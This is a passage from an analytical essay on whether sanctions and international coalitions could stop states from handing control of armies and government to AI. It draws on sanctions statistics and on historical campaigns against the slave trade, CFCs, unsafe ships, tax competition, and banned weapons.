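The Global Sanctions Data Base covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It leaves out threatened sanctions, but researchers can use it to measure how sanctions affect trade. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, use it to show that the number of sanctions in force rose from about 200 to about 600 in ten years. Governments very seldom use the strongest kind, complete trade bans, which affected 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s and have affected less than 0.1% since 2003.

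Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, quotes a research finding that targets of sanctions suffer large and often lasting losses, while the effects on senders "tend to be small and short-lived". This may be partly because senders can choose measures that hurt them little, and because most of their targets are much smaller than they are. Neither would be true of an attempt to cut off a leading economy.

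The largest recent test is the sanctions that the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and others imposed on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, almost all scholars expected the sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to make Russia withdraw. In 1990, by contrast, many economists predicted that sanctions would get Iraq out of Kuwait within a year.

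Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, measured how the new sanctions on Russia affected its trade up to the end of 2023. They compared Russia's trade with the countries that imposed the sanctions (the senders) to its other trade and to trade between many other countries, allowing for the size of each economy and for long-standing ties. The sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the senders by about 24% relative to its trade with countries that had imposed none. The researchers call this effect relatively small. The absolute fall may have been smaller still. If Russia's trade with the other countries rose by 10%, for example, a relative fall of 24% would mean its trade with the senders fell by only about 16%.

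Within the coalition, American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese sanctions had the smallest. In the European Union, which has a common sanctions policy, the effects were large for Sweden, Poland and the Czech Republic but small for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. Some members went beyond the common policy, as Poland did when it banned Russian coal. Spain, Portugal and Austria did only what the Union had agreed. No country in Africa, the Middle East or Central and South America joined the coalition.

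Yalcin and colleagues estimate that Russia's trade with each of China, India and Turkey grew by more than exporters' search for new customers would explain, which suggests that trading with Russia had become easier or cheaper. They think this might have made up for the trade Russia lost, or even left it better off, but they urge caution about the estimates. Figures for total trade cannot show whether Russia could replace the machines and components it needed most. A coalition that controls a chokepoint might do more damage than a 24% fall in trade suggests.

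In a survey completed in December 2025, Iacoviello argues that gradual escalation and weak enforcement gave Russia the chance to adapt instead of complying. He compares this with the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The League left out oil, the most important commodity, because its members feared a wider war and damage to their own economies. Italy built up its own industries, and the coalition gave up.

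Older cases fit this account. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4, and they advise against tightening sanctions slowly. A coalition against handovers would find this advice hard to follow. An offender that handed over control gradually would tend to draw a gradual response, with a small penalty for each further step, and would use the time to find other suppliers.

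### When the target is the United States or China

Russia's economy is roughly an eighth the size of China's at market exchange rates, and less than a tenth the size of America's. The statistics mostly cover big countries pressuring smaller ones, so they provide little direct evidence about targets as large as China or the United States. If the United States were the offender, the coalition would lack the country that imposed almost half of the sanctions in the Global Sanctions Data Base.

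The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is one of the few attempts by a group of smaller states to coerce the United States over a major political question. Americans needed the group's oil and could not quickly replace it, but Hufbauer and colleagues put the loss at only about 0.4% of US output. They counted the embargo as a success. Pape points out that the United States refused to change its policy towards Israel and that the Arab states then dropped the embargo. Pape seems right on the narrow question of whether the United States did what the Arab states demanded.

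A coalition would need far more leverage to inflict a more typical loss. Sanctions that forced other major policy changes cost the target an average of 5.5% of its output, compared with 0.7% for those that failed (both figures exclude Iraq). For a country with an annual output of $30 trillion, a 5.5% loss is $1.65 trillion a year. If the country expected handing control to AI to raise its annual growth rate by half a percentage point, it would expect to make up the loss in about eleven years, even with the sanctions still in place.

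International institutions would also be less help. The United States, China and Russia can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Yalcin and colleagues note that Russia has used its veto to protect other governments too, blocking sanctions on Niger after the 2023 coup there. A coalition against one of these powers would have to work through another body or create one.

The offender would also need a reason to comply. Iacoviello stresses that sanctions coerce only if the target believes they will end once it gives in. He doubts that American limits on China's access to chip-making technology meet this condition, as few people expect Washington to lift them whatever China does. A coalition that wanted to reverse a handover would have to say which decisions people must take back and how the offender could prove that they had. Otherwise the offender might conclude that its rivals wanted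 to hold it back regardless, and that automating faster was its best defence.

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when the sender and target had been on cordial terms and 19% of the time when they had been hostile. Most of the successes between hostile countries also involved force or the threat of it. So Europe and Japan might have more influence over the United States than China would, although they would also have more to lose.

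The record suggests that sanctions are more promising against the many countries that will buy their AI systems and chips from abroad, because these countries resemble the dependent states in Miller's study. A joint threat by the United States and China might deter most of them if it came before they had built their governments around AI. Both powers would also have to refrain from handing control to AI themselves. If either one did so, it could supply and protect every country that wanted to follow.

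## Historical cases: profitable practices that states tried to suppress

Sanctions statistics mostly describe one government pressing another to change a policy. A race to hand over control would involve many states and firms doing the same profitable thing, each with the excuse that the others were doing it too. Governments have tried to suppress practices like that before, among them the Atlantic slave trade, the sale of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the use of unsafe ships and the undercutting of corporate taxes. (Arms treaties, which limit what states may keep for their own defence, raise different problems.)

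### Britain against the Atlantic slave trade

In 1807 Britain banned its own slave trade, and it then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else's. It had been the leading offender. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, according to Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. (Robert Pape also wrote the sceptical review of sanctions cases.)

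British abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the slave trade, but for decades almost none of them accepted terms that would have made the promise effective. In peacetime a warship had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so Britain wanted treaties that let each navy search the other country's ships, with joint courts to try the crews. It also wanted the courts to condemn any ship fitted out for slaving, even if it was caught with no slaves on board. A similar rule could help prevent handovers of control to AI, because visible preparations may be easier to prove than the handover itself.

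Slave traders lost their ships if caught, but could avoid capture by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches, often the United States. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850, compared with about 771,000 in the 1790s. According to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the British navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols used more than 14% of the fleet.

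The slave trade collapsed when the countries buying slaves closed their markets. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and by September Brazil had given in. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. Marginal Revolution gives more of the credit to Brazil's own 1850 law, though it accepts that Britain had some influence on that law.

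Britain could not treat stronger countries this way. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were entitled to fly it, but backed down when the United States objected. France had accepted mutual searches in 1831, but French anger at the seizures forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845. The United States did not agree to searches until 1862, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

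The campaign killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease. Kaufmann and Pape put its economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. For a country with an output of $30 trillion, that would be about $530 billion a year. The navy, the diplomacy and the courts accounted for only 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest came from giving up the business, through lost slave trading, lower exports to the sugar colonies and more expensive sugar. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%, but the printed total appears to leave out lost exports to West Africa.) By these figures, abstaining cost Britain more than thirty times as much as punishing others. Abstaining might likewise cost the members of an AI coalition more than imposing sanctions.

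Britain also lost ground to the countries it was trying to restrain. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states that refuse to hand over control to AI would lose ground in the same way. Britain could still punish other countries because West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4% of its national income. A state that kept people in charge of its army and most of its industry might give up much more.

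In 1846 Britain weakened its campaign against the slave trade by ending the tariff that had favoured sugar from its colonies. Brazil and Cuba produced much more sugar and wanted more slaves to produce it, and by the late 1840s traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. British shoppers were helping to pay for the trade while sailors in the British navy died trying to suppress it. A coalition could make the same mistake if it kept people in charge at home but bought cheap goods from economies that had handed control to AI.

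Britain kept up the campaign largely because of domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish England. They made up about 21% of voters after the electoral reform of 1832, and from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart, so neither could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape also suggest that acting alone may have strengthened Britain's resolve. Governments that share a burden tend to ask whether they are carrying too much of it, whereas Britain came to treat the campaign as a matter of national prestige.

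So a single strong state with determined voters can avoid the problem of the ten governments that each wait for seven others. It is hard to say how often this will happen, because Kaufmann and Pape chose to study the most expensive moral campaign in modern history and found no other clear example of its kind. The campaign also had effects its supporters did not plan. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges it largely successful in the end, but only after corrections with very far-reaching effects. For instance, Britain's naval bases in West Africa arguably helped it colonize the region in the 1880s.

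### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Companies used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The chemicals were cheap, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

The treaty dealt with holdouts by restricting trade. Members may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, and the ban extends to some products that contain them. Once the large economies had joined, a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers. Poorer members had extra time to comply, and since the early 1990s richer ones have paid into a fund that covers much of the cost of switching. Industry had workable substitutes, some sold by the companies that had made CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

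A factory could still save money by cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned chemicals, CFC-11, were rising, although countries had reported almost no new production since 2006. EIA's *Major Climate Win* (2021), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, gives the increase as about 25% between 2012 and 2016. (It describes this as a rise in the concentration in the air, but the figure is for emissions. The concentration kept falling, only more slowly.)

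Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used air measurements to trace much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Inside Climate News reports in *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China* that at least 40% to 60% of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The likely source was illegal production for insulating foam, according to *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

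The emissions fell soon after the discovery. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 tonnes below its 2014 to 2017 average and about the same as before the increase, according to Science News. The other members could have moved to suspend China's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals, but they did not need to. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, calls the emissions the first known substantive violation of the treaty in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

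Exposure probably worked because the Chinese government had little to lose by acting. The producers seem to have been breaking China's own rules, and shutting them down did not make the country noticeably poorer or weaker. A government that had handed military planning to AI would itself be the offender, and stopping would mean giving up something it valued.

The increase also went undetected for about six years, even though CFC-11 leaves a trace in the air that no government can hide. In the two-state game, a delay that long raises the weight a state must give to next year's payoff from 0.5 to 0.89. Tracing the source took another year and depended on where the instruments happened to be. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn, Rigby and colleagues, 2021) used stations in South Korea and Japan. Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who led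 the study of global emissions, told Science News "I think we got lucky this time". Scientists never located the source of part of the increase.

### Unsafe ships under lax flags

At sea, a ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose a country he has no other connection to. Some countries attract owners by charging low fees and doing little to check safety. The owners save money on repairs and wages, while oil spills from their ships harm other countries.

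In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. The agreement, the Paris MoU (memorandum of understanding), now has 28 members, including Canada and Russia, though the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Inspectors check ships against international standards regardless of the certificates the ships carry. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs it and ban repeat offenders from all members' ports. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

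They also grade flags as white, grey or black by how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years. A ship needs a white flag to count as low-risk, which means fewer inspections. These are some of the results for 2023 to 2025:

| Flag | List | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
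| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | Black | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 32% |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are the largest registries that accept ships from anywhere, and all three are on the white list. They have thousands of customers who need European ports and could move to another flag, so they have good reason to stay on the list. The threat has worked less well on small registries that sell mainly to owners of bad ships. Comoros, Tanzania and Togo, which had the most bans between 2016 and 2018 according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, are still on the black list.

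That list shrank from 14 flags in 2018 to 10 in 2025. Some registries may have improved, but a flag also drops off the lists if its ships have fewer than 30 inspections in three years. The share of inspections that end in detention rose from about 3% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. The Paris MoU sees this as a possible sign of falling standards. The increase could also reflect better targeting, since inspectors concentrate on the ships they consider risky.

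The evidence that inspections prevent accidents is fairly weak. The equivalent body in Asia and the Pacific, which carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, asserts in *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* that a falling accident rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate prove the inspections' success. But the two rates could move together without one causing the other, for example if owners replaced old ships with newer ones that had fewer accidents and faults.

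Port inspection avoids some of the problems that defeat coalitions in game theory. A port that turns away a dangerous ship protects its own coast, so it has a reason to act even if other ports do not. The ship's owner bears most of the cost, and the country where the ship is registered, such as Cameroon, does not have to agree.

But ships can escape inspection by staying out of members' ports. The Paris MoU warns of ships that pass along its members' coasts without stopping, and Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes a growing number of ships flying the flags of countries that have never registered them. A "shadow fleet" also carries oil for countries under sanctions. If enough automated economies traded mainly with one another, they could avoid a coalition's markets in much the same way.

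### A minimum tax that other states can collect

Countries can attract companies by cutting taxes on profits, which puts pressure on other countries to do the same. In 2021 more than 135 states agreed on a minimum tax rate (International Bar Association, *Unpicking Pillar Two*, 2026). Multinational groups with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, coordinated the agreement.

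Suppose a French group makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some allowances for wages and buildings, the group's tax is €10 million short of the 15% minimum. The low-tax country has the first chance to collect the difference, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, France can collect it as the home of the parent company. If France has no such tax either, other countries where the group operates can divide the €10 million among themselves under the undertaxed profits rule. The group pays €15 million in every case, so the low-tax country gains nothing by refusing to collect the extra €10 million.

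This punishment is unusually well designed. The countries that impose it receive the money, so they have no reason to leave the job to others. They find cheating in company accounts that tax officials already examine. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026. Low-tax countries have joined in to keep the money for themselves. The United Arab Emirates introduced its own 15% tax in 2025, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's new 15% tax* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia will do so on 1 January 2027. Ireland expects its top-up tax to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

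The design did not work on the United States. President Trump withdrew American support on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration objected most to the undertaxed profits rule, which could have let other countries tax profits that American companies made in America. In May, Congress proposed a retaliatory tax, known as section 899, on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that in June the other members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed in principle to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from both rules that let foreign states collect missing tax, and that Congress then dropped section 899. The G7 (2025) statement calls the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding.

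In January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the tax negotiations adopted the exemption as part of a wider package. The OECD presented the package as preserving the gains already made (*International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*). Other countries may apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified then, and PwC expected further approvals to be contentious (*OECD announces agreement on range of new Pillar Two safe harbours*). The members have promised to review by 2029 whether the arrangement distorts competition.

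By late 2026 countries were writing the exemption into their laws while extending other parts of the tax. Ireland's finance bill, which the government expected to pass before the end of the year, backdates the exemption to 1 January 2026, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). The Irish top-up tax still applies to the profits that American companies make in Ireland. In September, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026), the OECD set out how countries will review one another's tax laws instead of assessing their own. The guidance also closes a loophole by generally not counting a tax towards the 15% if companies owe it only when another state would otherwise collect the money.

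So the tax survives, but it treats companies differently depending on where they are headquartered. In the earlier example, if the low-tax country had no top-up tax, an American group would owe other states none of the missing €10 million, though it would still be subject to America's own minimum tax. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* suggests that some foreign groups might move their headquarters to the United States, and that Congress might reconsider retaliation if other countries are slow to apply the exemption. Zorka Milin, a corporate transparency campaigner quoted by the International Bar Association, says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax.

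An exemption like this would do more damage to a coalition against handovers than to a tax coalition. A tax coalition can exempt its strongest member and still collect a lot of money from everyone else. But if the strongest state could freely hand control to AI, the others would face the competitive pressure that the coalition was supposed to remove.

### Why some campaigns worked better than others

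| | Substitutes | How visible cheating was | Need for the coalition's markets | Strongest holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Poor, since sugar grown by free workers cost more | Patrols could search ships only with their flag's consent | Weak, since slavers could sell in Cuba and Brazil | The United States, which resisted searches until 1862 |
| CFCs | Good | Clear in the air, but only after years | Strong | None, once every state had joined |
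| Unsafe ships | Good, since owners can repair them | Clear to an inspector on board | Strong, except for ships that stay away | Russia, now outside the system |
| Low taxes | Fair, since states can offer grants and credits instead | Clear in company accounts | Strong for multinational groups | The United States, which won an exemption |

The quality of the substitutes probably explains most of the difference between the first two campaigns. Countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, while sugar planters who gave up slave labor lost business to those who kept it. For a handover to AI, the nearest substitute is the same AI under human supervision. Giving up unsupervised AI would be more like giving up CFCs if supervised AI is almost as productive, and more like giving up slave labor if supervision makes a factory or an army much slower.

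A handover of control to AI would leave nothing as easy to check as these practices did. Enforcers in each case could examine something physical or financial, such as a ship's fittings, a sample of air or a set of accounts, and even then they failed for years to stop the Chinese factories and the slavers protected by their flags.

Restricting market access was useful because it did not require the offender's consent. A port can turn away a ship from Cameroon without Cameroon's agreement, and a tax office can pursue the local branch of a foreign company. The minimum tax goes further by removing the offender's gain, which is easy to do because the gain is money. If handing control to AI made a country's army faster, other states could penalize the country but could not take away the advantage.

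In both cases where the United States was the main holdout, the enforcers gave way. Britain, which had the world's strongest navy, gave way in 1841, and the rest of the G7 did in 2025. Nordhaus's climate club works only if outsiders do not retaliate, and in the tax dispute the threat of retaliation was enough to make the other G7 members give way. Brazil could not make a comparable threat in 1850. These are only two disputes, but they suggest that US leadership would help a coalition a great deal. Britain's example shows that a leading offender can become the main enforcer, though Britain changed because of religion and party politics, not by anyone's design.

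### The bias in remembered successes

People who propose a new coalition tend to mention the campaigns against the slave trade and ozone depletion because those campaigns succeeded. They less often mention the drug trade, which continues although almost every state has joined the treaties against it. Studying successful campaigns can show what they had in common, but we would also need to study the failures to learn whether they shared those features.

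Suppose states have tried to suppress 50 profitable practices and succeeded with ten, and that a great power backed all ten successful efforts and 30 of the 40 failed ones. Efforts backed by a great power would then have succeeded only a quarter of the time, but a historian who studied only the ten successes might conclude that such backing guarantees success.

People also remember these campaigns as shorter than they were. They tend to date Britain's success against the slave trade to the law of 1807, although the trade continued for another sixty years and British warships had to attack Brazilian harbours during that time. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that later generations have turned the naval campaign into a myth, and that liberals should learn from it to use force sparingly. People are less likely to misremember the minimum tax in this way because it is still in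 dispute. If the negotiations had ended in 2024, the tax would have looked like a clear success.

The bias can also run the other way and hide successes, because historians have little reason to write about a trade that never began. Some practices never spread because states discouraged them early, as American threats seem to have done with some nuclear weapons programmes. Nobody has a full list of attempts, so the four cases can't give a success rate. They are better evidence of how particular penalties worked and where they failed.

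## Historical cases: weapons that states agreed to limit

Arms agreements are the closest precedent for asking states to keep people in charge of armies that AI would make faster, because a state that gives up a weapon may lose a war and not just money, as it would by giving up sugar profits or corporate tax revenue. Such agreements are uncommon, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states have mostly armed as they liked, although negotiated limits could have given them the same balance of power for less money. Still, states have agreed to limits on battleships, germ weapons, poison gas and nuclear bombs. Some states broke or abandoned each of these agreements, and the consequences they faced depended a good deal on how powerful they were.

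### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could barely afford. In Washington in 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (British Foreign Office, 1924) allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five states also stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years. They had to make each surplus ship unfit for fighting within six months and finish scrapping it within eighteen.

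Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about one and a half times as large as the defender's. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60% it was 1.67 times. Japan accepted the lower figure because it expected to do worse in an open race. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the Japanese navy's view that Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". As a concession to Japan, the United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

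The treaty had no inspectors and set no penalties. Coe and Vaynman explain that it didn't need inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies or journalists would notice. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Only inspections could have shown which it was making, and Britain and others refused to accept them. Handing control to AI would be more like building aircraft than battleships, because the software that drafts a ministry's reports can also make its decisions.

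For more than a decade the members spent less on large warships. Costlow, who works at a think tank sceptical of arms control, points out that they were inclined to do so anyway. Britain was budgeting on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister had already concluded that his country could not pay for the fleet it had planned. This fits Barrett's finding that large agreements tend to require little more than states would do alone. The members also shifted their competition to cruisers. The treaty limited the size of cruisers, but their number was not limited until the members signed another treaty in London in 1930.

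In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the naval treaty. Any member could end the limits for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, so the only consequence of leaving was that the others could build too. This rule is the grim strategy from the two-state game. Norman Davis (1934), who led the American delegation at the naval talks, advised Washington against "tying a can on Japan" for something it had a legal right to do. He thought Japan had violated a separate treaty on China, but he wanted to leave that aside. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed "genuine regret" and accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. A few days later he told the American embassy in London that he planned no further reply.

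The United States and Britain were then slow to use their new freedom. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the American reaction sluggish. A replacement treaty in 1936, which Japan did not sign, let members exceed its limits if an outsider did so first, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019). The members used this clause in 1938 to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Costlow argues that the delay tempted Japan to strike while it still could, citing a Japanese government document from September 1941 that warned the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. If a coalition's only threat is to resume the forbidden practice, its members must be able to resume it quickly.

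### A secret germ-weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union, Britain and others. The convention bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. But *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control, biosecurity and global health* notes that it has no verification measures, so nobody could independently confirm that members had ended their old programmes. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

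The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In *Nuclear blindness*, Christopher Davis (1999) describes Biopreparat, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974 to develop weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. At its height it had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people, with perhaps another 15,000 in the defence ministry's laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The system could produce hundreds of tons of plague, anthrax, smallpox and other agents.

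Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating too. Davis reports that they did not believe it would be foolish enough to abandon its weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how Washington may have encouraged this mistake in the late 1960s with a deception campaign implying that it had a secret programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds a domestic motive, which is that Soviet biology had fallen behind and biologists who wanted to work on genetic engineering won support by promising the military new weapons. AI companies could similarly urge their own governments to hand control to AI by pointing to what a rival might be doing.

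In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. That year a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous", according to Davis. The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In the two-state game, a 16-year delay in detection raises the weight a state must give to next year's payoff to 0.96.

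Even then nobody punished the Soviet Union. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991, in secret. Another senior official defected in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the programme existed and ordered it to end. Western governments then helped convert the laboratories to civilian work. Russian officials have since denied that the programme was offensive, and outsiders have never been able to inspect the military laboratories.

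The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Costlow works, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The Soviet case fits, although Western leaders in 1990 also had a good reason to keep quiet. They wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms to succeed, and a public accusation could have helped his opponents. Members of a coalition against handovers would often have a similar reason for silence, because they would have other business with the offender.

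Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* recounts that the United States withdrew its support for the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would create false confidence. Pasechnik's defection suggests that insiders can also expose violations. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, and he revealed more than years of Western intelligence had. A handover would also have many witnesses, at least until the offending state had replaced most of its officials, so a coalition might do well to offer witnesses asylum and money.

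### Poison gas in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a system for verifying compliance, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Members declare their stockpiles, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch them destroy the weapons. By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of lessons for AI, lists the OPCW's authority to make such inspections among the measures that made past agreements effective, but no member had ever demanded one when the review was published.

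Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces attacked Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, with sarin in August 2013. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died. President Obama threatened air strikes, though the British parliament voted against taking part and Congress looked likely to refuse approval. Russia, Syria's ally, then worked out a deal with the United States that averted the strikes. The threat of force and Russia's help led Syria to join the convention, declare about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let foreign ships take the most dangerous of them away for destruction.

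President Bashar al-Assad kept some of his chemical weapons and went on using them. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in 2017, and struck again in 2018 with Britain and France after an attack on the town of Douma. Russia used its veto to end the work of an international team that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, eight years after it joined.

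The hidden weapons came to light after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions in May 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria has regained its rights in the OPCW and is asking for an end to the remaining special measures against it, Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports. An arsenal therefore stayed hidden for more than a decade despite a verified declaration, in one of the most closely watched countries in the world.

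Russia has faced much milder penalties than Syria. In November 2026, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties of the OPCW*. It cited the 2018 nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. After Salisbury, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats, and several later imposed sanctions, but none responded with missile strikes. In its 2026 statement, Britain was still asking other members to support an independent investigation into who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the OPCW was also running out of money in October 2026 because members, above all the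 United States, had not paid their dues on time.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, openly treats its members unequally. It recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but they have not disarmed.

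In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Five other countries have built them since the treaty opened for signature in 1968 or shortly before, and one of those gave them up:

| State | Position under the treaty | Weapons | Response of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Built by about 1967, never declared | The United States tacitly accepted them in 1969 |
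| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | Suppliers restricted nuclear exports, then exempted India in 2008 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 | The United States cut aid several times, but resumed it when it needed help in Afghanistan |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six, then dismantled them | Sanctions, mainly over apartheid |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First tested in 2006 | UN sanctions since 2006 |

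The United States did most of the punishing of countries that sought nuclear weapons, and it stopped when other goals mattered more to it. Miller found in his study of sanctions that American threats worked better on countries that depended on the United States. Many of those countries, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, could also rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise made their own nuclear weapons less necessary, and they risked losing an ally if they built them. A coalition that asked a state to keep people in charge of its army might have to offer a similar promise.

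North Korea had no alliance with the United States and little trade to lose. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. President Clinton's administration considered bombing the country's reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

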